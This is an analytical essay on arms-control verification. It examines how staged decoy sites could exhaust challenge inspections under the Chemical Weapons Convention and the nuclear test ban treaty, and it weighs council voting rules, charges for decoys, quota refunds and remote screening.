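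Gan's game includes secret advances but not staged evidence. Adding decoys to the game would raise the cost of monitoring. If most of that cost came from visiting suspicious sites, a violator could double it by staging one decoy for every site already under suspicion. In Gan's example, doubling the cost would be enough to prevent the agreement.

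## Can a council vote stop the requests that decoys provoke?

A council vote can stop a request that is plainly malicious or baseless, but a request provoked by a good decoy looks like neither. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour from a council of 51. The test ban rule would avoid more inspections, but would also block more requests that named a real violation. Neither rule has been applied to a real request. By late 2026 no state had asked for a challenge inspection under the Convention, so underuse has been a bigger problem than overuse.

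### Thirty-one votes in twelve hours

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no yearly quota. A member may request any number of challenge inspections, at any place on another member's territory or under its control, and the host has no right of refusal. The main protection against needless requests is a vote in the Executive Council, where 41 member states sit for two-year terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the annex on verification set out the procedure:

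1. The requesting state sends its request to the Council and, at the same time, to the Director-General, who heads the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).
2. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required details and helps the state to fill any gaps. Preparations then begin.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention, and only by three quarters of all its members. The requesting state and the state to be inspected take no part.
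4. The Director-General notifies the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Council's deliberations may not delay them.
5. The host must let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival.
6. The Council reviews the inspectors' report. It considers whether the host broke the Convention and whether the requesting state abused its right.

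Three quarters of 41 is 30.75, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Because the rule counts all members, a government that abstains or stays away in effect supports the inspection, as the lawyer Masahiko Asada points out in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The two states that may not vote have the same effect if they sit on the Council. If both do, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or stay away.

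A single regional group can therefore come close to guaranteeing an inspection. According to the OPCW, the group of western European and other states, which includes the United States, has ten seats. Suppose the United States requested an inspection of a Council member from another region. If all 30 other members from outside the western group voted against it, they would be one vote short of the 31 they needed. If the host were not on the Council, those regions would have exactly 31 votes.

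In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) reports the discussions of 28 experts who worked through an imaginary case. They thought the Council was "extremely unlikely" to vote to stop an inspection. Many Council representatives worked in Brussels, not at the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, and might not get instructions from their governments in time. If the Council failed to meet within 12 hours, the inspection would go ahead.

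### Red light or green light

The Convention has a red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a council votes to stop it. Under a green-light rule, an inspection goes ahead only if the council votes for it. Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states began signing in 1996, disagreed for a long time over which rule to adopt. According to *Article IV*, an American commentary on the treaty, one camp wanted a red-light rule with a deadline for the council's vote. The other wanted a green-light rule, and some of its members wanted approval to require a two-thirds majority.

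They settled on a green-light rule, under which an inspection needs the council's approval, but required fewer votes than a two-thirds majority, which would have been 34 of 51. At least 30 members must vote in favour within 96 hours of the council receiving the request.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
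| Deciding vote | 31 against stops the inspection | 30 in favour allows it |
| Members needed to block an inspection | 31, who must all vote against | 22, who need only withhold support |
| The same, if both states concerned are members and cannot vote | 31 of 39 | 20 of 49 |
| An absence or abstention | Helps the inspection | Helps the host |

If a third of each council supports a request, a third opposes it and a third stays away, the inspection goes ahead under the Convention but not under the test ban treaty.

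Under the green-light rule, a violator with enough allies would have little need for decoys. It could block an inspection if 22 governments withheld their support, and governments reluctant to offend either side could help by staying away. Under the red-light rule, it would need 31 governments to vote within half a day that the request was frivolous, abusive or out of scope. Decoys are more useful under this rule because the violator cannot lawfully refuse an inspection and has little hope of winning the vote.

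There is no quota to use up, so the decoys would have to exhaust the OPCW's money or staff. In the hypothetical case that Tucker's experts discussed, inspecting one chemical complex of about 700 acres took 30 of the OPCW's 200 inspectors, so seven such inspections at once would have needed 210. The cost of that one inspection also forced the organisation to cut its routine inspections for the year.

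In November 2026 the OPCW was short about €21 million, a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters). An organisation in that position could run short of money after a few large inspections, even though the law doesn't limit how many it can carry out.

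### Why a good decoy passes the vote

The Convention allows a request to be stopped only if the requesting state had no serious basis for its suspicion, misused its right to request an inspection, or asked about something the Convention does not cover. None of these grounds applies to a government that a decoy has fooled, because it has seen genuine signs of what looks like a weapons plant, reported them honestly and asked about an activity that the Convention bans. A more convincing decoy gives that government a stronger basis for its request.

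In the imaginary case, the United States acted on three pieces of intelligence. An American doctor passed on a worker's claim that a plant was making "gas warfare agents". In an intercepted telephone call, two managers discussed a shortage of ingredients for a defence ministry order. Infrared images showed unusual activity at night. The Council did not have the votes to stop the inspection. Even with this evidence, its members could not have known whether the plant made weapons, made pesticides or existed to attract inspectors.

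Under a green-light rule, members can also reject a request because its evidence is too weak. This may make matters worse, because a violator tries to hide its real site and wants inspectors to notice its decoys. A council that approves only the requests with the strongest evidence may approve visits to the decoys and reject the visit to the violation.

Decoys can also discredit later requests, because a government whose last several inspections found nothing may seem to be harassing the host even when it names the real site. Under the Convention, the Council would already have considered after each inspection whether the request was abusive. If it finds abuse, the requesting state may have to pay part of the inspection's cost.

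The voting rule affects how quickly a run of empty visits would do this damage. Suppose about a fifth of each council opposes a state's first request, and each empty visit turns three more members against further requests. On the test ban council, 40 of the 51 members would support the first request, but only 28 would support the fifth, which would fail. On the Convention's Council, the number against would rise from nine to 33 after eight empty visits, and the ninth request would be the first to fail. Nobody knows how fast support would fall, but a red-light rule lets an honest government be wrong more times before the council blocks its requests.

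### Could a council learn to recognise decoys?

Supporters of council votes could reply that members would improve with practice, especially if technical experts advised them. A council that had seen several decoys might notice what they had in common and stop requests that fitted the pattern.

The Convention's Council is badly placed to stop requests provoked by decoys, because it has only 12 hours to vote and may not know which site it is voting on. A request must give the size and type of the site, but the requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the host has to receive it. Tucker's experts advised states to do so, because the suspected state will probably see the request or hear about it from a Council member. Without the location, Council members cannot check the site against satellite photographs.

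The suspected state may even sit on the Council. According to *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026), Sudan held a seat until May 2027 when the Council was examining allegations in November 2026 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons. Sudan could not vote on a request to inspect its own territory, but it would receive a copy of the request. Evidence detailed enough to help members recognise a decoy would also show the suspected state what other governments knew.

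The test ban treaty gives its council a better chance. Members have four days and know the estimated location of the event and the boundaries of the proposed search area. They also receive data from the treaty's worldwide monitoring stations, along with any explanation the host provides, which is due within 72 hours. Two features would still limit what they could learn about decoys:

- The treaty's technical staff may analyse the data, but they may not tell the council whether they think a state has complied.
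- The host's explanation helps only if the host wants to avoid a visit. The commentary observes that a state that answers slowly risks an inspection that a prompt answer might have prevented. A state that wanted inspectors to visit its decoy could therefore answer late or badly.

Whether expert advice would help depends on which requests the council stopped. In the earlier example, there are 90 suspicious sites, one of them real, and enough money for 18 visits. Suppose the other side requests an inspection of every site, and the inspectors choose at random among the requests the council lets through.

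| Share of decoy requests stopped | Chance that the council stops the true request | Chance of finding the violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | about 20% |
| 50% | 20% | about 32% |
| 10% | 50% | about 11% |

A council vote helps only if the council is more likely to stop a decoy request than the true one. A council that stops half of all requests at random gains nothing, because it is as likely to stop the true request as any other. If decoys look more convincing than the hidden violation, a council that insists on strong evidence nearly halves the chance of finding the violation.

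A requesting state with limited visits already has good reason to screen out decoys before making a request. The council can improve on that choice only if it has information that the requesting state lacks. Much of that information would have to come from other governments, and they may not share it. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that the OPCW's Director-General had to appeal to members in November 2026 for whatever they knew about Sudan.

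Learning to recognize decoys would also require examples, and there are none. Each example would require a visit, and a violator could change its methods once inspectors had exposed a decoy. Political disagreement would make the lessons harder to apply. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* reports that consensus in the OPCW's Council collapsed as states' diplomacy over chemical weapons became more confrontational. Governments that cannot agree on how to respond to the use of these weapons would probably also disagree about whether a suspicious warehouse was a decoy.

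A vote is more useful against decoys once inspectors have seen the place. A test ban inspection can last 60 days, and the council can extend it by up to 70 more. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days. They then carry on unless a majority of all council members, 26 of 51, votes within 72 hours to stop them. After that, if the inspectors recommend ending the visit, it ends unless two thirds of the council objects. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority in favour.

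If the team had exposed a decoy by the time of its first report, the council could send the team home about 30 days early. Members would then be judging the inspectors' findings, which are far better evidence than suspicious signs seen from outside. Such a vote would save less time under the Convention, because its challenge inspections last only 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend them.

### Nearly thirty years without a request

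Robert Mathews, another contributor to Thakur and Haru's book, writes that in 1992 some of those following the negotiations expected at least three or four challenge requests a year in the Convention's early years. That would have meant 15 to 20 requests in the first five years, but no state made one. OPCW's July 2025 *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* confirmed that there had been none since the Convention took effect in 1997. Searches of open sources found no report of a request after that, up to early December 2026.

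Governments have investigated suspicions by other means. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom after the use or threatened use of poisonous chemicals. In Sudan's case, some members had by November 2026 asked for an explanation under Article IX, and the OPCW had offered technical help. The UK government had earlier pressed Sudan to release the findings of its own investigation, in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

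Asada suggests four reasons for the lack of requests. The discussion is mainly about the United States, which publicly accused Iran in 2003 of stockpiling chemical weapons but never asked for an inspection.

One reason a government may not request an inspection is the fear of finding nothing. The public may treat an empty inspection as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for the accusing government to act alone later, so that government may prefer to leave the other state under suspicion. Decoys would strengthen this fear, and a violator might not need many of them. If other governments believed that some suspicious sites were fakes, they would see a greater risk of embarrassment in every request.

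The second reason is retaliation. A state that has been inspected can request an inspection in return. American law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, but the Convention does not, so a retaliatory request could lead the United States to breach the Convention. The third reason is that a request must include the information behind the suspicion, and governments worry that this will reveal their intelligence sources. A request provoked by a decoy would reveal some of them without uncovering a violation. The fourth reason is relations between the two countries, which may matter more to a government than its suspicion does.

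The four considerations have deterred every request, including those that might have been justified, and fear of losing the vote is not among them. The record therefore provides little evidence about whether the blocking vote deters frivolous requests.

Syria shows how strong this reluctance can be. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, because a government that knows enough to aim a missile can specify a site for inspectors. One of the targets, the Barzah research centre, had already passed two inspections that the Council ordered by a special decision. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, had warned that if OPCW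 inspectors went to Syria and found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the organisation.

In May 2026, after a new Syrian government had opened undeclared sites to inspectors, the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets left over from Bashar al-Assad's rule, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Under the Convention, any member could have requested an inspection of those sites years earlier. That might not have worked, because the requesting state would have needed to know where to send the inspectors. In at least one case, Assad's own chemical weapons experts provided that information in August 2025, according to the OPCW (2026).

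On this evidence, the failure to use challenge inspections has been a much greater weakness than overuse. States have never flooded the OPCW with requests, but they have repeatedly accused one another of violations without requesting a challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest means of checking. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent by requesting one. A book by Busch and Pilat criticised the OPCW for not using challenge inspections, although a review from NDU Press (2018) replied that such calls may go further than member states want. Under the Convention, only states can request a challenge inspection, so the OPCW's staff cannot start one.

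Challenge inspections also become harder to carry out when they go unused for years. Inspectors normally serve at most seven years, so several groups have trained for a challenge inspection and left without taking part in one. By May 2025, 51 of the Convention's 193 members had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. The OPCW warned that gaps like these could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly.

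Members disagree about whether to make challenge inspections more common. Britain has argued that they would deter cheating more effectively if states used them regularly when they had significant concerns. India has objected that entering another country's house should not become "casual, routine, repetitive", and that frequent requests would invite abuse. Both arguments have some force when violators use decoys. If inspections were common, one visit that found nothing would attract less attention and do less harm to the next request. But frequent visits would cost more, and a violator could waste more of the budget.

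Several proposals would make an inspection less of an accusation. In 1989 Britain suggested a visit that any state could request without alleging a breach, but developing countries thought it too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. In 2000 South Africa proposed a purely technical inspection, midway between the routine and challenge types. Asada suggests that, without any change to the Convention, a state could request a challenge inspection of a friendly country to settle a technical question, and other states might follow its example.

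## Who should bear the cost of an inspection that finds nothing?

A state that stages a decoy should pay for the visit it causes, and the inspecting side should have that visit restored to its quota. Searches of open sources found no treaty with such a rule. Existing agreements split the ordinary costs between visitor and host or pay them from a common budget, and they penalise only states that request inspections in bad faith. A charge on decoys would help fill this gap, but it would have to be far higher than the cost of a visit to deter cheating on its own. It could be much lower if combined with the quota refund.

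### How treaties divide the bill

Under the CFE Treaty, the inspecting state paid for its team's travel to the host's point of entry and home again. The host provided nearly everything in between. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, required the host to supply meals, lodging, work space, medical care and transport for up to nine inspectors and ten crew members, for as long as ten days. The host also had to guard and refuel the inspectors' aircraft. If inspectors wanted to fly over a site of 20 square kilometres or more, the host normally had to lend them a helicopter.

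New START divided costs in much the same way. The host paid for the team's food, lodging and transport inside the country, and the inspecting side paid to have its own aircraft serviced.

Under rules like these, a violator who builds a decoy already has to pay to feed, house and drive the inspectors who visit it. The cost is small, though, and an honest host pays just as much when inspectors visit a legitimate warehouse.

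The OPCW pays for a challenge inspection out of a budget to which all members contribute, so a violator that wastes the inspectors' time pays only its usual share. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes an exception for states that own chemical weapons, which must pay to destroy them and for the inspections that verify their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. In the early years, members argued about which costs this included, such as inspectors' salaries. The rule covers only weapons that a state has, so it does not apply to a state whose suspicious building turns out to be empty.

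### Penalties for the state that asks

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to refrain from "unfounded" requests. If the Executive Council finds that a request was abusive, it "shall examine whether" the requesting state should bear any of the cost. The Council must therefore consider a charge but need not impose one, and the text sets no amount.

The test ban treaty is more specific. According to the American commentary *Article IV*, its council may take these measures if it rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for the same reason:

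- require the requesting state to pay for any preparations by the treaty's technical staff
- suspend that state's right to request inspections for a period
- suspend its right to sit on the council for a period

The council can impose these penalties without asking the full conference of members. The listed payment would usually be modest because it covers only preparations. Suspending a state's right to request inspections is more serious and could even reward a violator. If a series of inspections that found nothing persuaded the council that the most persistent accuser was abusing the process, a suspension would stop that accuser from requesting more, though other states still could.

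All these penalties apply to a requesting state that acts in bad faith. When a host uses a decoy, however, the host causes the false alarm, so a council that reviews the case fairly will find no abuse by the requesting state and have nobody to charge for the inspection.

It might try to act against the host instead. Both treaties oblige an inspected state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, and a government could argue that staging a fake weapons plant breaks that duty. After reviewing an inspection, the Convention's Council may take "appropriate measures", which might include demanding payment. But an empty building is not a chemical weapon, and the host would reply that it had demonstrated its compliance by letting the inspectors in. No council has had to decide this question.

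### Has any rule charged the host for a false alarm?

Iraq is the nearest example in arms control. According to United Nations records, the Security Council made Iraq liable for the full costs of destroying and removing its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, under Resolution 699, and preserved that liability in a later resolution on long-term monitoring. In principle, then, Iraq owed money for visits whether or not they found weapons. But the rule did not single out false alarms that Iraq had caused, and the Council imposed it on a country that had just lost a war. States negotiating as equals would probably not accept full liability.

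The law of the sea offers a better model. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship on certain suspicions, for instance that the ship has no nationality. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss or damage, provided it has not committed "any act justifying" the suspicion. A ship that has committed such an act loses the compensation but does not have to pay for the boarding. The reason for the act does not matter, so a captain who behaved suspiciously out of carelessness loses the compensation, as does one who meant to mislead.

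Rival governments have also billed each other for inspections. The US Department of State's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002) sets out how the parties to START I did this. Every three months, each side sent the other an itemised list of the goods and services it had provided, such as aircraft fuel and lodging for resident monitors. Where the two sides had provided comparable services, neither paid. Otherwise, the side that had spent more billed the other for the difference. Bills were due within 30 days, and undisputed bills accrued interest if still unpaid after 180 days.

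Some items had flat rates, such as $15,000 for a flight taking monitors to a permanently watched facility and $36,000 for certain flights delivering equipment. Negotiators could also set a flat rate for an exposed decoy. They might not welcome more paperwork, since the Congressional Research Service says New START changed the START I system partly to reduce cost and complexity. Setting the amount and deciding when a host owes it would be harder.

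### How large a charge would have to be

Take the earlier case of one violation hidden among 89 decoys, with 18 visits. Let the violator gain 1,000 if nobody detects the violation and lose 1,000 if inspectors find it, and let each decoy cost 1 to build. The chance of detection is 20%, so cheating is worth on average

0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 89 = 511

Inspectors will expose an average of 17.8 decoys in the year's 18 visits (18 × 89/90). To remove the profit, each exposed decoy must cost the violator 511/17.8, or about 29. That is 29 times what the decoy cost to build and almost 3% of the gain from the whole violation.

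A charge equal to the price of a visit would rarely make a violation unprofitable. If a charge of 29 units equals the OPCW's 1999 average of roughly $100,000 an inspection, a gain of 1,000 units equals about $3.5 million. The charge would remove the profit only from violations worth less than that. For a violation worth $1 billion, the charge would have to be about $29 million per exposed decoy, nearly 300 times the price of the visit.

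The result also depends on a guess about the violator's motives. If the gain were 2,000 and the loss still 1,000, the necessary charge would rise from 29 to about 74. Governments would have to make this guess years before anyone cheated.

A charge per exposed decoy also does little to limit the number of decoys. Inspectors with 18 visits can expose at most 18, however many the violator builds, so in practice the charge works like a single fee for a decoy campaign of any size. Going from 89 decoys to 187 raises the average number exposed only from 17.8 to 17.9, but it cuts the chance of detection from 20% to less than 10%. A violator free to choose would build about 187, and the charge would then have to be about 35.

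Even at the right level, the charge does not make inspectors more likely to detect a violation. If the negotiators underestimate the gain from cheating and the state cheats anyway, inspectors still miss the violation four times out of five.

### Giving the visit back

A quota refund improves detection directly. If inspectors could prove that every decoy they visited was staged, those visits would not count against the quota, and the inspectors could continue until they reached the real site. With 90 sites, that would take about 45 visits on average and 90 at most.

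Treaties already exempt inspections from the quota when they go wrong for other reasons. The CFE Treaty did so when the host refused a challenge inspection or when circumstances outside the inspecting state's control delayed the team. New START had a rule closer to what is needed against decoys. Before an inspection of a missile or bomber base, the host had to state how many deployed weapons were there. If fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were present, the team could leave the country without using up an inspection. The threshold was 30% for submarine missiles and 70% for bombers. Inspectors did not have to show that the host had moved the weapons to spoil the visit. The rule applied only before the inspection began, so it did not exempt completed visits.

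In practice, inspectors would be able to prove that a site was a decoy only some of the time. Suppose they can do so at half the decoys they visit. Because proven decoys don't count against the quota, each decoy visit uses half a visit on average. A quota of 18 then allows about 36 visits, and the chance of finding the violation rises from 20% to 40%. Cheating is still worth 111 on average. If inspectors could prove more than about 56% of the decoys, cheating would no longer be profitable, even without a charge.

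The table shows how a refund changes the charge needed to remove the profit. The charge applies only to decoys that inspectors can prove.

| Rule | Chance of finding the violation among 90 sites | Charge needed with 89 decoys | Charge needed if the violator chooses the number of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge only, all visited decoys proven | 20% | 29 | 35 |
| Charge only, half proven | 20% | 57 | 69 |
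| Charge and refund, half proven | 40% | 6 | 26 |

With 89 decoys, the refund cuts the necessary charge from 57 to 6. If the violator can add decoys, its best response to the refund at this low decoy price is to build about 270, which raises the necessary charge to 26. Cheap decoys still cause harm under a refund, but the refund helps inspectors more than a charge alone can, because it also gives them a better chance of finding a violation they failed to deter.

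With refunds, an inspectorate that planned for 18 visits might have to find the people and money for 36. A charge equal to the price of a visit is too small to deter much by itself, but it pays for the replacement visit that the refund allows.

An honest host would also want a limit on refunds. If a treaty refunded visits without limit, a country with many innocent sites that look suspicious could face far more inspections than it had agreed to, especially if inspectors were too quick to call a site a decoy. Negotiators could cap refunds at 18 a year, so that no host received more than 36 visits a year. A violator could still exhaust that larger number, but it would need about twice as many decoys to keep the same chance of escaping detection.

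Neither a payment nor a refund makes up for the time lost on an inspection that finds nothing. The test ban treaty sets no yearly quota on inspections, but a state need not accept two at once. A decoy could therefore keep inspectors away from the rest of the country for as long as 130 days.

### What would count as a decoy?

A rule that depends on proving intent will usually fail. Inspectors who find an empty building with heavy power cables and armed guards may be sure that someone built it to attract them. But the host can say that it cancelled a project or that it guards all its warehouses. The evidence of intent would be in the host's files, which inspectors have no right to search.

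Charging for every empty visit would avoid the argument over intent but remove the deterrent. If the earlier country with 40 innocent places that look suspicious complies, all 18 visits find nothing and it pays 18 charges. If it cheats and adds 49 decoys, an average of 17.8 visits find nothing, so it pays slightly less. Even a very high charge gives the state no reason to comply, because a charge deters only to the extent that a violator expects to pay more than an honest state.

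Charging only for proven decoys restores that difference, but mistakes would still be expensive. In the same country, fewer than ten of the 18 visits would fall on decoys, so the charge for each would have to be about 56 even if inspectors proved every decoy. If they also mistook one innocent site in 20 for a decoy, an honest government that received 18 visits would pay an average of about 50 a year.

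A better test would be based on conduct, as in the law of the sea. The host would owe the charge if it carried out an activity on an agreed list of suspicious signs, did not announce it beforehand, and did not explain it satisfactorily when asked. Inspectors could check most of this from records, without guessing at motives.

Some of the necessary procedures already exist. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member must answer a request for clarification within ten days. If the requesting state finds the answer inadequate, the Council can have a group of experts examine the information. The test ban treaty invites but does not require states to give notice of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more. An agreement could make this notice compulsory and charge a state for any inspection provoked by an unannounced explosion. The 660-ton Soviet explosion in 1960 would have been well above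 the threshold.

Under this rule, a violator that uses a decoy would have to either announce and explain it, in which case the site may no longer look suspicious enough to attract an inspection, or say nothing and pay the charge. An honest state can avoid the charge by sending a notice, which is a small burden unless the activity is itself a military secret.

A violator could give an explanation that is true but hard to believe. For example, it could announce that a heavily guarded building is a seed store and stock it with seeds. Inspectors would go anyway, find seeds, and have no grounds for a charge. A violator could also use small decoys, such as a 250-tonne explosion, that fall below the threshold for notice. An announcement could also hide a real violation, for example if a state set off a nuclear device alongside an announced chemical blast. A state that gives notice should therefore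 be exempt from the charge but always remain open to inspection.

The refund could use a looser standard than the charge, because a mistaken refund exposes an honest host to one more visit, while a mistaken charge makes it pay and labels it a cheat. The inspecting state might get a visit back whenever the host had failed to announce the activity, even if the host explained it later. The host would be charged only if it had neither announced the activity nor explained it afterward. The inspecting state should not decide either question, because calling an empty site a decoy would let it recover the visit and avoid the embarrassment of a mistaken accusation.

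### States that can afford to pay, and states afraid to ask

A fixed charge that is heavy for a small country may be trivial for a large one. Negotiators could scale the charge to national income, as the UN's scale of assessments does for members' dues. That would be fairer, but a charge deters only if it is large compared with the gain from cheating, and a state's income is a poor guide to that gain.

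Collecting the money would be difficult too. Under the test ban treaty, whose text the CTBTO publishes, a member loses its vote if its unpaid dues reach two full years' worth, unless the conference accepts that it could not pay. An agreement could apply the same penalty to unpaid decoy charges. However, a state close to completing a decisive violation would care little about losing a vote, and the OPCW's shortfall in 2026 shows that a major power can withhold even its ordinary dues. Deposits would be more reliable because the inspectorate could draw on them without sending a bill. At $100,000 a visit, a deposit of $1.8 million from each state would cover 18 replacement visits. A deposit large enough to deter a billion-dollar violation would exceed $500 million, which few governments would agree to lodge.

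Compensating inspectors with extra visits avoids some of this trouble. For each proven decoy, the treaty could return the visit and add another. If inspectors could prove that half the decoys they visited were decoys, those visits would not reduce their allowance on average. A wealthy violator could not pay to avoid the extra visits, although it could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

Charging the requesting state for visits that find nothing would be the worst arrangement. In the example, a government that used its 18 visits sensibly would still find nothing on almost all of them, and at $100,000 each it would owe about $1.8 million a year. Fear of finding nothing already discourages requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the requesting state normally pays none of the bill, so cost probably doesn't explain why no state made the request over Syria that Greengarden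 recommended.

Charging the host for a decoy might make it a little easier for governments to request inspections. A government whose inspectors exposed a decoy could point to the host's bad faith instead of having to explain a failed inspection. But it might have to reveal intelligence to show why the site had looked suspicious, which is a reason to base the test on notices and explanations that both sides already have. The host would also have an incentive to respond by accusing the requesting state of abuse. To keep every empty inspection from becoming a dispute over which side acted in bad faith, the treaty should state that failure to prove a decoy is not evidence of an abusive request.

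## How far does remote checking before a visit protect the quota?

Remote checking protects a quota well if it clears most of the decoys and leaves the real site under suspicion. Inspectors with 18 visits and 90 suspicious sites have a 20% chance of finding the violation. If they can first rule out nine decoys in ten, and wrongly rule out the real site only one time in ten, their chance rises to about 90%. A violator can undo much of this gain by hiding the real site better, because inspectors will not visit a place that no longer looks suspicious. The 1996 test ban treaty has the most detailed sequence of checks, but it is not in force, so no state has used its inspection procedure on a real suspicion.

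### What screening does to the odds

Screening covers any check that is cheaper than a visit, such as studying satellite images or asking the host for an explanation. The pass rate is the share of sites of one kind that still look suspicious afterwards. Let r be the pass rate of the real site and q the pass rate of decoys. If the violator builds k decoys, about qk of them survive, and inspectors with m visits find the violation with a probability of about

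r × m / (qk + 1)

If there are enough visits for every remaining site, the probability is simply r.

| Real site's pass rate | Decoys' pass rate | Decoys left out of 89 | Chance of finding the violation with 18 visits | Decoys that cut the chance to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | No screening | 89 | 20% | 89 |
| 90% | 50% | about 45 | 36% | 160 |
| 90% | 10% | about 9 | 90% | 800 |
| 50% | 10% | about 9 | 50% | 440 |
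| 10% | 50% | about 45 | 4% | None needed |

With pass rates of 90% and 10%, a violator needs about 800 decoys to achieve what 89 would achieve without screening. Deterrence improves by a similar factor. When the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, screening raises the number of decoys needed to defeat 18 visits from 36 to 315. It also lowers the cost per decoy above which cheating is no longer worthwhile, from about 0.7% of the gain to about 0.08%.

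Inspectors can reach these pass rates by combining weaker checks. Suppose a single check keeps 95% of real sites and 32% of decoys under suspicion. With that check alone, inspectors who can make 18 visits have a 58% chance of success. A second, independent check of the same quality lowers the combined pass rates to about 90% and 10% and raises the chance of success to 90%. A third check lowers the chance of success to 86%, because 18 visits were already enough to cover every remaining site and the extra check only adds another chance of dropping the real one. Inspectors should therefore stop screening once the remaining sites fit within the quota.

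All these pass rates are assumptions. A government could estimate its own by building mock sites at home and counting how many pass its analysts' checks, but a small trial would give only a rough estimate. If two mock decoys out of 20 passed, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 32%. At 32%, the chance of finding the violation would be 55%, not 90%. A real violator might also build better decoys than the government's own testers.

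### The test ban treaty's steps

The test ban treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sea and air and collect radioactive traces. By November 2025, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified and operating, according to CTBTO (2025), the organisation preparing to carry out the treaty. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, cite an American estimate that a state wanting 90% confidence of escaping the seismic stations would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, gave a more cautious figure in 2026, saying that the network can detect nuclear explosions of 500 tons or more (NBC Namibia).

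As in the 1960s, though, the stations can only shorten the list of suspicious events. Chalmers and Wingo quote a British view that no known remote method can determine unambiguously whether an underground event was man-made and nuclear.

A state that is still suspicious can ask the other state for an explanation, either directly or through the treaty's Executive Council. The answer is due within 48 hours. The treaty encourages states to try this first but lets them request an inspection straight away. After a request, the host has 72 hours to give the Director-General an explanation, and the council has 96 hours to decide, with 30 votes needed for approval. If the explanation is convincing, the requesting state can withdraw its request without using up a visit.

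Negotiators disagreed about whether the council should have to wait for the host's explanation before deciding. According to *Article IV*, some states wanted compulsory consultation and a technical evaluation, ending in a formal report on which the council would base its decision. Others wanted the consultation to run alongside the council's deliberations, because short-lived traces of an explosion could disappear during a long wait. The second group largely prevailed. The council can use whatever the host says within the 96 hours, but it need not wait for a report. Drafters of another agreement who are worried about decoys could copy this arrangement, since it adds a check without delaying the decision.

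After the council approves an inspection, the inspectors' methods become more intrusive in stages.

| Stage | Time limit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Six days after the council receives the request | Present their mandate and a first plan |
| First phase | 25 days after approval | Look, photograph, measure radiation, take samples and record aftershocks |
| Continuation | 60 days in all | Also survey underground with radar, seismic waves, and magnetic and gravity measurements, and ask to enter buildings |
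| Extension | 130 days in all | Use the methods named in their request for more time |
| Drilling | No fixed stage; the council decides within 72 hours of a proposal | Bring up radioactive samples from the suspected explosion |

The second phase follows the day-25 progress report unless the council stops the inspection. An extension, like drilling, needs a majority in favour.

The sequence protects the host from unnecessary intrusion and lets inspectors first collect the evidence that fades soonest. CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques* explains that aftershocks become rarer soon after an explosion, so the team sets up about 40 small groups of seismometers early on. The team also samples the air and the gas trapped in shallow soil as soon as possible, before short-lived radioactive elements decay. The cavity left by the explosion lasts longer, so inspectors can look for it in the later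 phase. In some types of rock, a one-kiloton explosion 200 metres down could leave a cavity about 17 metres across.

The phases also limit how much time a decoy can waste. Because a host need accept only one inspection at a time, longer inspections mean fewer of them in one country. Inspectors could complete fewer than three a year if each lasted 130 days, and six if each lasted 60. If the first phase exposed each decoy and the council ended the inspection about three days after a progress report on day 25, they could complete 13. They might fit in more if teams reported earlier.

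The violator would not have to pay for any of this, because under the treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023) the organisation reimburses the host for all expenses related to the team's stay and work there. The protocol also limits the team to 40 people at any one time, except during drilling, so a single decoy cannot occupy an unlimited number of inspectors.

### Where the early phase cannot look

During the first phase, inspectors may not enter buildings, except to pass through one that covers the entrance to a mine or cavern. After that, they must persuade the host that they need to go inside and could not do the work from outside. They then negotiate the terms with the host, which may still refuse in exceptional cases if it can give a reasonable justification.

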